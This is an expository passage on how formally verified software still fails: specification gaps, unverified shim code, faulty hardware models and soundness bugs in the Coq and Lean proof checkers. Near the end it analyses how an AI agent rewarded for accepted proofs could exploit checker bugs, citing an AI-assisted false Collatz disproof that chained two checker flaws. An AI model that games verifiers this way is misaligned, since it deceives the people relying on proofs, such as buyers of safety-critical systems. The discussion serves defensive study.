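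Monniaux and Boulmé found that most of the known bugs in CompCert were in the steps that expand instructions and print them as assembly code. CompCert printed some multiply-and-add instructions with their arguments in the wrong order. A research version for another processor printed "and" where the instruction list had "nand", which flips every bit of the result. On four processor families, a faulty check for whether two registers were the same led to incorrect code for copying memory. Programs rarely use the misprinted instructions, so nobody had noticed those errors earlier.

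None of the problems lay in the proved parts. Monniaux and Boulmé also knew of no wrong code caused by the conversion out of Coq, although specialists put a lot of effort into making that step safer. They suggest that ordinary, systematic testing of the printing code would do more good.

A proof guarantees this pattern to some extent. When proved code does something nobody wanted, either the specification allowed it or an assumption failed, so the bug counts as a flaw in the specification or the assumption. But the specification of C could have been so poor that CompCert's optimizer produced nonsense with a valid proof, and six CPU-years of testing would probably have revealed the problem.

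Some of the errors in CompCert's assumptions had done no harm yet. For several processors, the list of registers that a shorthand instruction overwrites was incomplete, but CompCert kept nothing important in the missing registers. A developer could have added a common optimization that uses those registers, proved it correct, and released a compiler that generates wrong code. Similarly, a learned cost function that fails to penalize a dangerous region can be harmless until going through that region becomes a shortcut.

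### Sixteen bugs in distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives when one fails. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to get right. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017) spent more than eight months examining IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, interfered with the network and disk while the systems ran, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

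Of the 16 bugs found, 11 were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified code to the operating system. The shim, the specification and the auxiliary tools were typically only a few hundred lines each.

| Location | System | Bug |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | IronFleet | It does not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Specification | Chapar | A check in an example client program always passes |
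| Verification tools | IronFleet | The build tool reports success when the prover has crashed |
| Verification tools | IronFleet | Interrupting the verifier makes it report that there were no errors |
| Verification tools | IronFleet | The prover comes with incompatible libraries and crashes |
| Shim: messages | Verdi | A request that arrives in pieces crashes the server |
| Shim: messages | Verdi | A client can hide extra commands inside a request |
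| Shim: messages | Chapar | A duplicated packet brings back an old value |
| Shim: messages | Chapar | A lost packet can keep later updates from appearing |
| Shim: messages | Chapar | The remains of an oversized message corrupt the next one |
| Shim: disk | Verdi | A half-written log entry crashes the server at every restart |
| Shim: disk | Verdi | A crash while the server saves a snapshot loses data |
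| Shim: disk | Verdi | A server that can't open its snapshot carries on as if there were none |
| Shim: limits | Verdi | A large catch-up message crashes the server that receives it |
| Shim: limits | Verdi | A large catch-up message stops the sender from answering clients |
| Shim: limits | Verdi | Preparing a very large catch-up message crashes the sender |

The duplicated packet shows how a system with a correct proof can still be faulty. Chapar is supposed to provide causal consistency, meaning anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Suppose clients A, B and C use three different servers.

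1. A stores the value "NA" under the name *key*, and A's server sends the update to the others.
2. A replaces "NA" with "Request", and the server sends that too.
3. B reads *key* and gets "Request".
4. B answers by storing "Reply" under the name *key-effect*.
5. The network delivers the packet from step 1 to C's server a second time, and the server writes "NA" over "Request".
6. C reads *key-effect* and gets "Reply", then reads *key* and gets "NA".

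C can now see the reply but not the request. Chapar's safeguard is that a server applies an update only after it has applied all the earlier updates that the new one depends on. This check stops updates that arrive too early, but the duplicate in step 5 passes because it arrives after everything it depends on has been applied.

Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but the shim layer sends its messages by UDP, a simple internet protocol that can lose packets or deliver them twice. When Fonseca and colleagues reported the bug, the developers replied, correctly, that their theorem guarantees causal consistency as long as communication works the way their model describes. They also suggested fixes, one of which was to stop using UDP.

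None of the 16 bugs was a mistake in a protocol, although Fonseca and colleagues had looked specifically for such mistakes. The last bug in the table is nearly an exception. The function that crashes came from proved code and would return the right list if it had enough memory. But the proof didn't consider how much memory the function needs. When one server falls more than 500,000 requests behind, the function runs out of memory, and servers crash one after another. Fonseca and colleagues blame the environment in which the code runs, which is fair, but the proof still didn't protect operators from these crashes.

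Two of the bugs in the verification tools combined to make a proof meaningless. The prover crashed because the package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. IronFleet's build tool missed the crash because it scanned the verifier's output for the number of errors, found zero, and stopped before the line reporting the crash. It would therefore approve any program, including one that asserts a falsehood. Both bugs were outside the code that does the logical reasoning, where errors are a separate problem.

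Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems that companies use every day: Cassandra, etcd, LogCabin and ZooKeeper. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing this count directly with the zero protocol bugs found in the verified systems. The unverified systems are bigger, do more and have far more users to report bugs than the verified ones, which are research prototypes. Still, more than eight months of searching the verified systems without finding a protocol bug is good evidence that the proofs helped.

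Such a proof may cover only a small part of a whole system. The 12 protocol bugs were about 2% of the same sample, while 230 bugs were in the code that stores data on a single server and 160 were in the tools that administrators use. A team that had proved only its protocol correct would have avoided only the protocol bugs, though these were perhaps especially serious.

### File systems, archives and the Linux kernel

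Searches of other kinds of software have found a similar pattern. FSCQ is a file system with a machine-checked proof that it preserves saved data through a crash. In 2018, testers ran 300 short tests on it that each performed one file operation, simulated a crash and checked what was left on the disk. One test showed that FSCQ could lose data even after a program had explicitly asked it to write the data to disk. The developers fixed the bug, which came from an optimization in the unproved code that connects FSCQ's C and Haskell parts.

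The same campaign found ten new bugs in two unverified Linux file systems, btrfs and F2FS, but none in the unverified ext4 and xfs, even after running many more tests on them than on FSCQ. Long use and repeated repair can therefore also make software hard to break, but the result doesn't mean that ext4 is safer than a verified system. Donaldson (2026) points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that what random testing finds depends as much on how reliable the software already is, and on how much earlier testing has cleaned it up, as on how clever the tester is.

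A more recent test involved lean-zip, a program for compressing files that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the proof assistant Lean. One of its main theorems concerns files smaller than a gigabyte:

> decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan had the AI agent Claude attack lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or damaged inputs (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, 2026). Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't find out the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand.

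It found no memory error in lean-zip's own code, but it did find one in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime asks for *n* + 24 bytes of memory. It does this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file claims to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum comes out as

> (2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 − 2⁶⁴ = 23

The runtime then sets aside 23 bytes and lets the program read far more than that into them. A 156-byte file can trigger the error. It affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, so a proof about any program that used this function relied on a faulty assumption.

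The other bug was a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which had no theorems about it. This code tried to reserve as much memory as the header specified, whereas the standard unzip program first compares the specified size with the actual file.

The 105 million runs are weaker evidence for the proved code than they seem. The fuzzers and their companion tools mostly watched for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in unproved code. The unproved archive reader had no memory error of its own either. To test the theorem, Gopinathan would have needed to compress many files, decompress them and compare the results with the originals.

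*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it involves two programs that do the same job. Linux lets users add small programs to its kernel after checking that they are safe. Under a scheme called BCF, a user whose program fails this check can supply a proof that it is safe, and about 5,000 lines of C in the kernel check the proof. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in this code while describing it mathematically. The code did not check some proof steps at all, and a forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program.

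They then wrote Keel, a replacement checker with its own machine-checked proof. In a test on 1,891 genuine proofs, Keel accepted every proof the old checker had accepted, plus 16 valid ones the old checker had rejected. It also rejected the forgeries. When they gave it 64 million random or damaged proofs, it never crashed or leaked memory.

The numbers 13 and zero overstate the contrast, since Cai and colleagues tested their own program and had found the 13 bugs by careful analysis rather than random testing. Keel's guarantees still depend on the correctness of the part of the kernel that determines what needs proving, the tool that prints its code, and the C compiler. But the experience of Cai and colleagues suggests that verification can find bugs before anyone finishes a proof, because somebody has to write down exactly what each line should do.

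A program can misreport a decision even when the decision itself is proved correct. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a proof checker that AI agents wrote and verified, which prints "verified" when it accepts a proof. As a test, the developers swapped the commands for acceptance and rejection. The altered version printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof, but it still passed verification because the theorem covered the decision and not the message. The developers then extended the theorem to cover the choice of command. Similarly, a warehouse robot with a proved policy could correctly decide to stop but keep moving because an unproved motor driver misinterpreted the signal.

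### Searching the specifications

Most of these searches ran programs and looked for bad behaviour, which is a poor way to find a missing requirement. IronFleet's server, for example, correctly ignored the second copy of a request if the network delivered it twice, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer ignored duplicates, and it still passed verification. A bank that used the modified server might have taken the same payment from a customer twice.

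IronFleet's developers knew about the omission but did not consider it a bug, because their definition of the property didn't include ignoring duplicates. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Their definition was legitimate, but Fonseca and colleagues were experts and didn't notice the omission at first, so an ordinary customer could easily miss it.

One way to look for such omissions is to damage a program on purpose and see whether it still passes verification. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes related methods that test the specification itself, for instance by automatically making small changes to it. These methods found ten errors in 14 specifications, including at least one in each of the six that came from real verified systems. Only two of the 16 bugs in the earlier study were specification errors, perhaps partly because such errors are hard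 to find without specialised tools. Specification errors also occur in other fields. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), published during a dispute with the vendor of the cryptographic library libcrux, reported a wrong constant in the library's specification.

Fonseca and colleagues convincingly explain why the proved parts did so well. A single programming mistake can cause a failure in ordinary software, but a failure in proved software also requires a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, that lets the first one through. If a programmer and a specification writer each forget about duplicate requests one time in ten, and they work independently, both will forget only one time in a hundred.

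The warehouse robot has this protection for the parts of its software that a person specified, such as the rule that it must brake when somebody comes within 1.4 metres. It has very little for the forbidden patches, because the policy and its specification are not independent there. If the recordings have a one in ten chance of missing the forklift corner, the chance that the policy and the specification both omit it is also about one in ten, rather than one in a hundred.

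## Case reports from verified kernels, protocols and cryptographic libraries

The systematic searches counted bugs across whole systems. A case report follows one failure closely enough to tell whether the theorem was false, was true but did not apply to the system people were running, or was about the wrong property. Case reports can show that a kind of failure happens, and how, but not how often. People generally publish them when something has gone wrong or when a project is the first of its kind, so routine successes go unreported.

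### seL4 and the time a computation takes

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel cut down to a few jobs such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Gerwin Klein and colleagues described its proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). They wrote an abstract specification of what each call to the kernel should do, and proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of C never do anything the specification rules out. A later proof extended this to the compiled binary, which removed the compiler from the trusted computing base.

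The project allows an unusual comparison between testing and proof on the same code. Testing and ordinary use found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof found another 144, nine times as many. Most of the 144 were simple mistakes in which programmers had mistyped something, misread the detailed design, or changed one place and forgotten another. On Arm processors, for example, the interrupt controller returns the value 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of the kernel checked for zero. Klein and colleagues had found the deeper errors earlier, when they proved the design against the abstract specification. The difference is large, though the comparison may be a little unfair to testing, since a team that plans to prove its code has less reason to test it hard.

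Besides the correctness of the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware, the proof assumes that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly and that devices do not alter its memory. A network card or disk controller can write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty one could overwrite part of the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, add that the verified kernel uses only one processor core, and that its proof assumes the hardware translates memory addresses correctly instead of modelling the translation.

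Timing attacks exposed a different limit. seL4's developers had also proved that one program cannot learn another's data except through channels the system's designer allows, but this proof does not cover leaks through timing. Suppose two programs are not allowed to communicate but take turns on the same processor. The first program can send a 1 by reading enough memory to fill the cache, the processor's small store of recently used data, or send a 0 by doing nothing. The second program then times reads of its own data. If they are slow, the first program has pushed that data out of the cache, so the bit was a 1.

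The seL4 kernel can leak information through timing channels while following its specification. *The Last Mile* (2014), by David Cock and colleagues, measured these channels and found that defences that had worked well on older processors worked less well on newer ones. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks of 2018 used cache timing to read memory that the attacking program was not permitted to access.

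The theorem about secrets is true, but it applies only to the channels in its hardware model. The developers acknowledge in their list of assumptions that this model is incomplete.

### Moving the boundary down to the hardware

A verification project can shorten its list of assumptions by proving some of them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did this for xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. Their proof covers the compiled file of 8,725 machine instructions, so it does not assume that the compiler, the assembly code or the start-up code is correct. The file runs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer with eight cores, address translation, interrupts, devices that write to memory, and power cuts at any moment. AI agents did most of the proving, and the project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions.

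The main theorem limits what the computer can print. If a user types `echo hello world`, the computer can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. A computer that prints nothing would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover whether one program can learn another's data, so it doesn't rule out the timing channels that affected seL4.

The work uncovered 13 bugs, ten of them in the kernel. One bug surfaced because two parts of xv6 could write to the console, and their separate correctness proofs could not be combined. Both proofs required exclusive control of the same hardware buffer, which the two parts could have overflowed on a real machine by writing at the same time. Another bug had survived because people had tested xv6 only on QEMU, a hardware emulator. QEMU starts with a certain memory-management feature on, but the RISC-V specification requires it to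 start off. On a compliant chip, the kernel would have received requests it could not handle.

The proof now relies on a description of the hardware, which can also be wrong. One of the 13 bugs was in the official RISC-V model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also wrote 77 short tests and compared their model's results with those from QEMU and, where the hardware allowed, from a real circuit board and a simulated processor. They found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but the model's disk carried out requests strictly in order, while QEMU's disk sometimes reordered them. A theorem that assumes ordered requests does not apply to a computer whose disk reorders them, so they changed the model and repaired the proof.

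The proof checker had also accepted a theorem that was close to worthless because it was about the wrong property. It was meant to show that the file system survives a power cut, but it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, losing whatever the user had saved. An agent had noted this in one bullet point of a long design document, which neither researcher had read in full. They found out when they asked an agent to confirm that every project was finished. In the final version, the disk keeps its contents between restarts.

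To check what the theorem about printed output means, a sceptic would still have to read 4,627 lines of definitions and 21,212 lines of the RISC-V model, together nearly four times the length of the kernel's source code. That much reading would not be worthwhile for a single kernel, but the RISC-V model comes from the organization that maintains the processor standard, so, like a widely used proof checker, it has many users with a reason to examine it.

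In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about its machine code. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description, nearly the same number as for xv6.

### Needham–Schroeder and the honest participant

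A proof about a communication protocol needs a model of the attacker as well as a model of the machine. In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol by which two people on a network, say Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only its owner can read. Once they know each other's keys, they exchange three messages:

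1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number *a*, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob sends back *a* with his own random number *b*, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back *b*, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read *a*, and only Alice could have read *b*, so each seems entitled to conclude that the other is taking part. Burrows, Abadi and Needham reached roughly this conclusion in *A Logic of Authentication* (1989), which gives formal rules for deriving what each party may believe after each message.

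Gavin Lowe broke the protocol in 1995. In his attack, Alice starts an ordinary session with Mallory, a legitimate user with a public key. Mallory decrypts Alice's first message and re-encrypts it for Bob, who thinks that Alice is contacting him. Bob encrypts his reply for Alice, so Mallory can't read it but can pass it on to her. Alice finds her own number *a* inside, takes the message for Mallory's reply, and sends *b* back encrypted for Mallory. Mallory can now decrypt *b* and send it to Bob. If Bob is a bank, it will treat Mallory's next instruction as coming from Alice.

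Burrows, Abadi and Needham had allowed for hostile outsiders but had said that their logic did not deal with untrustworthy participants. Their conclusion applies only if everyone with a key is honest, so that Alice never gives *b* to someone who will misuse it. A small change repairs the protocol. Bob includes his name in the second message, so Alice sees that it did not come from Mallory and stops.

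The attack needs no mathematics beyond the three messages, but it took 17 years to appear in print even though the protocol was short and famous. That is some evidence against relying on interested readers to find such mistakes. Lowe later showed, in 1996, that an automatic tool could find the attack once its user had described a network in which one participant cheats.

The warehouse robot's theorem also depends on participants behaving well. If a driver regularly cut through the forklift corner to finish early, the program would have good statistical evidence that the corner was allowed.

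### WPA2 and the key that stayed secret

When a laptop or phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Changhua He and colleagues proved in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005) that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm whom it is talking to. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on the same handshake in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, usually known as KRACK. It works like this:

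1. The device receives the third message, sends the fourth, and installs the new key.
2. The attacker stops the fourth message from reaching the access point.
3. The access point has heard nothing, so it sends the third message again, as the standard tells it to.
4. The device installs the same key a second time, which sets its packet counter back to the start.

The counter matters because the device uses it, together with the key, to produce a string of bits called a keystream, and then combines the keystream with the packet. If the counter repeats, the keystream repeats. Write ⊕ for the operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, and suppose that two four-bit packets, 0110 and 0011, both meet the keystream 1011:

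> 0110 ⊕ 1011 = 1101
>
> 0011 ⊕ 1011 = 1000
>
> 1101 ⊕ 1000 = 0101 = 0110 ⊕ 0011

The attacker sees only 1101 and 1000, but XORing them cancels the keystream and leaves 0101, the XOR of the two original packets. If the attacker correctly guesses that the first packet was 0110, they can work out the second, since 0101 ⊕ 0110 = 0011. Guessing is often easy because much network traffic begins in predictable ways.

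Some Linux and Android devices did even worse. Their software erased the key from its own memory after installing it, so the second installation used an all-zero key.

KRACK is consistent with the theorem, because the attacker never learns the key that the two sides agreed on and never impersonates either of them in the handshake. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that the proof did not model when a device installs the key, so it did not cover a device installing the same key twice. The theorem was true and applied to real networks, but it covered only the secrecy of the key, and people had wanted their messages to be private. The repair was again simple, because a device can refuse to reinstall a key that it is already using.

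This seems the hardest of these failures to guard against by reading a list of assumptions, because every assumption on the list would have been true.

 

### libcrux and hpke-rs

A repeating counter also appears in a dispute over two open-source cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in them, nine in unverified code and four in verified specification and proof code. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits and later released a competitor to hpke-rs, so both sides have a stake in the dispute. But Symbolic Software's reports quote the faulty lines of code, which anyone can look up.

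No theorem covered any of the nine bugs. In hpke-rs, the message counter was a 32-bit number that silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, with much the same effect as KRACK. Another bug made decryption fail in Signal's software. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* describes a third, in the code that checks digital signatures. In one version of the signature standard, software must reject a signature if any of certain numbers in it reaches 130,994. The format can't express a number above 131,072, but libcrux set the limit at 262,066, so this check could never reject a signature. Honest signers never produce the forbidden values, so the likely harm was that libcrux would accept a signature that other software rejects. Cryspen fixed this bug in March 2026.

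The other four bear more directly on what a proof is worth. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* traces one of them to the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key. One step turns a bit *y* into a large number by computing

> (3329 × *y* + 1) / 2, rounded down

This turns 0 into 0 and 1 into 1,665. The formula adds 1 because the usual way to round a division is to add half the divisor first. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, the correct constant for the reverse step, where the divisor is 3,329. So it turned 0 into 832 and 1 into 2,496. The running code used the correct formula.

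A proof that correct code matches an incorrect specification should fail, but this one passed because the build was set to accept the module without checking it. The build also accepted an unchecked, false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, all fit into a single bit. It skipped slow modules by default, and no automated run ever turned on the full check. Cryspen's documentation still listed the module as verified for correctness.

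The fourth error was in a definition of multiplication for the signature code, which computed *x* × *x* instead of *x* × *y*. Symbolic Software's conclusion that every proof built on this definition is unsound is probably too strong, because the definition was hidden from the automatic prover, which worked from separate, unproved statements that describe multiplication correctly. As long as no proof reveals the definition to the prover, the proofs are about ordinary multiplication. A proof that did reveal it could combine it with the statements it contradicts and derive anything.

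Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied to the first round of reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), before the specification errors were public. He acknowledged two bugs, one of them his own, and said both were in unverified code. He argued that this is the normal pattern. HACL*, an older library he helped build, has about 135,000 lines of C generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more commonly found bugs in the connecting code. Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and invited people to look.

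Symbolic Software presented the ML-KEM errors as a refutation of Bhargavan's claim. The claim still holds if "verified code" means running code that a checked proof covers, since none of the thirteen findings is a mistake in such code. But a customer reading the documentation had no way to know which proofs the checker had checked. The checker would also have accepted wrong code in the modules it skipped, so the proofs for those modules were no evidence that the code was right. Bhargavan replied that every change must pass verification again before it enters the library, but this gives little assurance about modules that the checker skips.

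Kobeissi also compared Cryspen's work with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how they managed these failures, including how systematically they documented the verification boundary and whether automated builds ran the proofs. Two projects are a small sample, and Kobeissi, who chose them, was a party to the quarrel. The VIPER dispute gave buyers reason to ask which steps a vendor has proved. Kobeissi's comparison, though limited, suggests they should also ask for the log of the checker's last complete run and a list of everything it skipped.

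### Two checkers for Arm's firmware

Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture lets a computer run programs in protected areas that even its operating system can't read. The protection depends on firmware called the Realm Management Monitor. Arm's specification gives the conditions that must hold before and after each call to the monitor. Engineers turn these conditions into small test programs, and the tool CBMC searches for inputs that violate the conditions. Researchers had also used a proof assistant to prove an early prototype of the firmware correct.

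Arm (2024) asked in conference slides whether people could trust these guarantees, and compared CBMC with a second tool, ESBMC. ESBMC reported 23 new violations, so a clean result from CBMC had not ruled out violations. The new violations are not necessarily security holes, because a violation can come from the firmware, the specification or the test program that joins them.

Both tools can check a program by following its loops for a limited number of rounds. If a tool stops after eight rounds and a fault appears only in the ninth, its report of no violation is true but does not apply to longer runs. If the tool did follow the ninth round and still reported no violation, the report is false because of an error in the checker.

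## Errors in the tools that check proofs

A bug in a proof checker can affect every theorem checked with it, rather than just one theorem as a bug in a specification does. In Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), only a small part of the system determines whether a proof is accepted, which limits this danger.

### Why the kernel is small

Most of a proof assistant consists of tools that help people or AI agents find proofs, for instance by searching libraries and filling in routine steps. Mistakes in these tools do little harm, because the tools must write out each proof in a simple formal language and pass it to the kernel, which checks every step against a fixed set of rules and rejects invalid proofs.

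This arrangement matters more as proofs get longer. In August 2026, a team at Anthropic had the AI model Claude write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The finished proof depends on 29,511 smaller theorems, all of which passed a recheck. Few people will read them, so confidence in the result depends mainly on the kernel and the statement of the final theorem.

A mistake in the kernel is serious because anything follows from a single falsehood. Suppose a bug lets the kernel accept a proof that 0 = 1. Multiply both sides by the warehouse robot's true expected cost:

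> 0 × *J*c(π) = 1 × *J*c(π), so 0 = *J*c(π)

Logicians write False for a statement that should have no proof. People who look for soundness bugs try to get a checker to accept a proof of False, because every other statement follows from it. A vendor could then use that checker to prove that its robot never enters a forbidden patch, whatever the robot actually does.

Finding such a bug doesn't make earlier theorems wrong. A proof that never used the faulty rule is still valid, and users can confirm this by running the repaired checker on it.

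### The record in Coq and Lean

Coq's *critical-bugs.md* is the developers' list of serious bugs since version 8.0, released in 2004. By version 8.20, twenty years later, it contained 49 fixed bugs and six open ones, or nearly three a year. For 27 of the 55, the developers noted that coqchk, a separate program that rechecks finished proofs, was unaffected. The other 28, between one and two a year, affected or might have affected both programs.

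Many of the bugs were in optional components that speed up calculations. One component translated Coq definitions into the programming language OCaml and changed the name `α` to `__U03b1_`. If a user had already given something else that name, the component treated the two as the same, and a proof could exploit this to make True and False equal. Nobody is likely to do that by accident, but an honest user could easily have run into another bug, which made every calculation with very large numbers wrong on 32-bit computers.

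VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes a bug in Rocq's core rules. In Rocq, a proof by induction is a function that calls itself, and each call must take a smaller argument so that the chain of calls ends. Rocq missed some cases in which two functions called each other and the argument grew, so it could accept a "proof" that justified each claim by appealing to another, forever. The bug is now listed in the public register of security vulnerabilities, as OSV's *CVE-2026-72703*, which suggests that people have begun to treat proof checkers as possible targets for attackers.

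Lean's kernel has had soundness bugs too. In July 2026, its developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already get a false proof accepted in more direct ways.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

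A more serious case, involving the Collatz conjecture, followed within days. The conjecture is about a procedure that starts with any positive whole number. If the number is even, the procedure halves it. If it is odd, the procedure triples it and adds 1. The same rule is then applied to each result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

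On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a formal disproof produced with AI assistance. It had no missing steps, and the official Lean kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. The disproof was nevertheless invalid, and skybrian quotes the Lean developers' explanation in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

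The first bug was in how the kernel checked definitions of new data types. Lean allows a type to contain itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the kernel builds a simplified auxiliary type. Some types have a "phantom" parameter, which none of their contents mention. The kernel dropped this parameter when it built the auxiliary type, so it never checked the expression supplied for it. The disproof supplied an expression that broke Lean's rules.

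An ordinary user could not have done this by mistake, because the part of Lean that reads what users type does check the label. To get a false proof accepted, someone had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

nanoda did check the label, but the older version had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted one field from a record, nanoda did not verify the name of the record's type. The disproof used an expression of this kind as its label. The Lean kernel never looked at it, and the old nanoda looked at it and approved.

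Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's current version contained the fix. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, whose fuzzing had earlier exposed the overflow in the Lean runtime, reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the disproof exploited a nanoda bug someone else had just reported, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that models capable of finding the Lean bug had become available. Both possibilities are worrying. If the model had read the report, then publishing a bug in one checker helps an attacker until everyone has upgraded. Otherwise, the model found both bugs and combined them.

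The case came to light quickly partly because a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts attention. If a false theorem stated that one company's robot was safe, the vendor and the buyer would both welcome the result, and nobody would have a particular reason to examine the proof closely.

Lean's developers then examined their kernel more closely. The August notes from Lean (2026) list 12 kernel changes, including the two July fixes. Five of these fixed definite soundness bugs, one fixed a possible bug, and most of the others made the kernel stricter as a precaution. Two of the five bugs, including the one behind the Collatz disproof, also affected comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from someone who may be dishonest.

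Even with a perfect kernel, a proof assistant can show an invalid proof as verified. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue checkmarks beside a tiny, meaningless proof. The proof exploited a fault in a function that cuts up strings of text, not in the kernel's logic. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes a similar problem in Rocq, where the command that lists a proof's assumptions can fail to report that a safety check was switched off, although coqchk does reject the proof in that case.

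### Accidents and attacks

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, has long argued that soundness bugs do little damage in practice. Schmalz (2012) asked on the Isabelle mailing list whether some other prover offered stronger guarantees, and whether the difference mattered. Paulson replied, "I have never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs". He said he had seen plenty spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties. In July 2026, he wrote about the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, and allowed that "a new and monstrous bug" could turn up in Isabelle the next day.

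The Coq bug list mostly supports Paulson. Coq's developers rated many of the bugs as unlikely to arise by chance, often because a user would need a specially written plugin or a doctored file. A false theorem gets through by accident only if its author believes something untrue and then makes a mistake that happens to trigger a flaw in the checker. This is rare but possible. One bug was found when a developer named Tassi ran coqchk on an existing library of mathematics, and according to the list, somebody could have exploited it by mistake.

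Paulson's experience, though, comes mainly from people who had reasons to believe their theorems before they proved them. An AI agent trained to get proofs accepted earns the same reward for a valid proof as for one that exploits a bug. Suppose that one in a million faulty proofs slips past the checker. A person who submits a single faulty proof has a one in a million chance of fooling it. A program that submits *N* different ones succeeds with probability

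> 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*

which is about 63% for a million attempts. Real attempts are not random draws, and a capable agent that reads the checker's source code may need far fewer.

The risk that an agent will exploit a soundness bug also depends on whether the theorem is true. If the theorem is true and fairly easy to prove, the agent will probably find a valid proof before it finds a bug. If the theorem is false, no valid proof exists, so the agent can succeed only by exploiting a bug. The risk is therefore highest when a vendor keeps an agent searching for a proof that an unsafe robot is safe.

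Paulson's record is good evidence about proofs that people write in good faith, and probably about most AI-written proofs of true theorems too. It provides very little evidence about proofs produced by a long search under pressure to get a result.

### Several checkers

One way to find errors in a proof checker is to run the same proof through checkers that different people wrote. A talk from Lean (2026) lists the official kernel, written in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. Anyone can submit another checker to a public site, and a disagreement between two checkers reveals a bug that running either one alone would have missed.

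A second checker gives much less protection against attacks than against accidental errors. Two checkers with unrelated bugs will seldom both miss the same accidental error, but an attacker can look for a bug in each checker separately and then combine the two, as in the Collatz disproof.

The checkers also have to be independent of each other. lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of data types was translated from the official one. nanoda did not have the bug, and the release notes from Lean (2026) recommend that anyone who may face malicious proofs upgrade nanoda as well as Lean. The buyer of a proof can easily rerun it on the current versions of several checkers, and again whenever somebody reports a new bug.

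### Verifiers for neural networks

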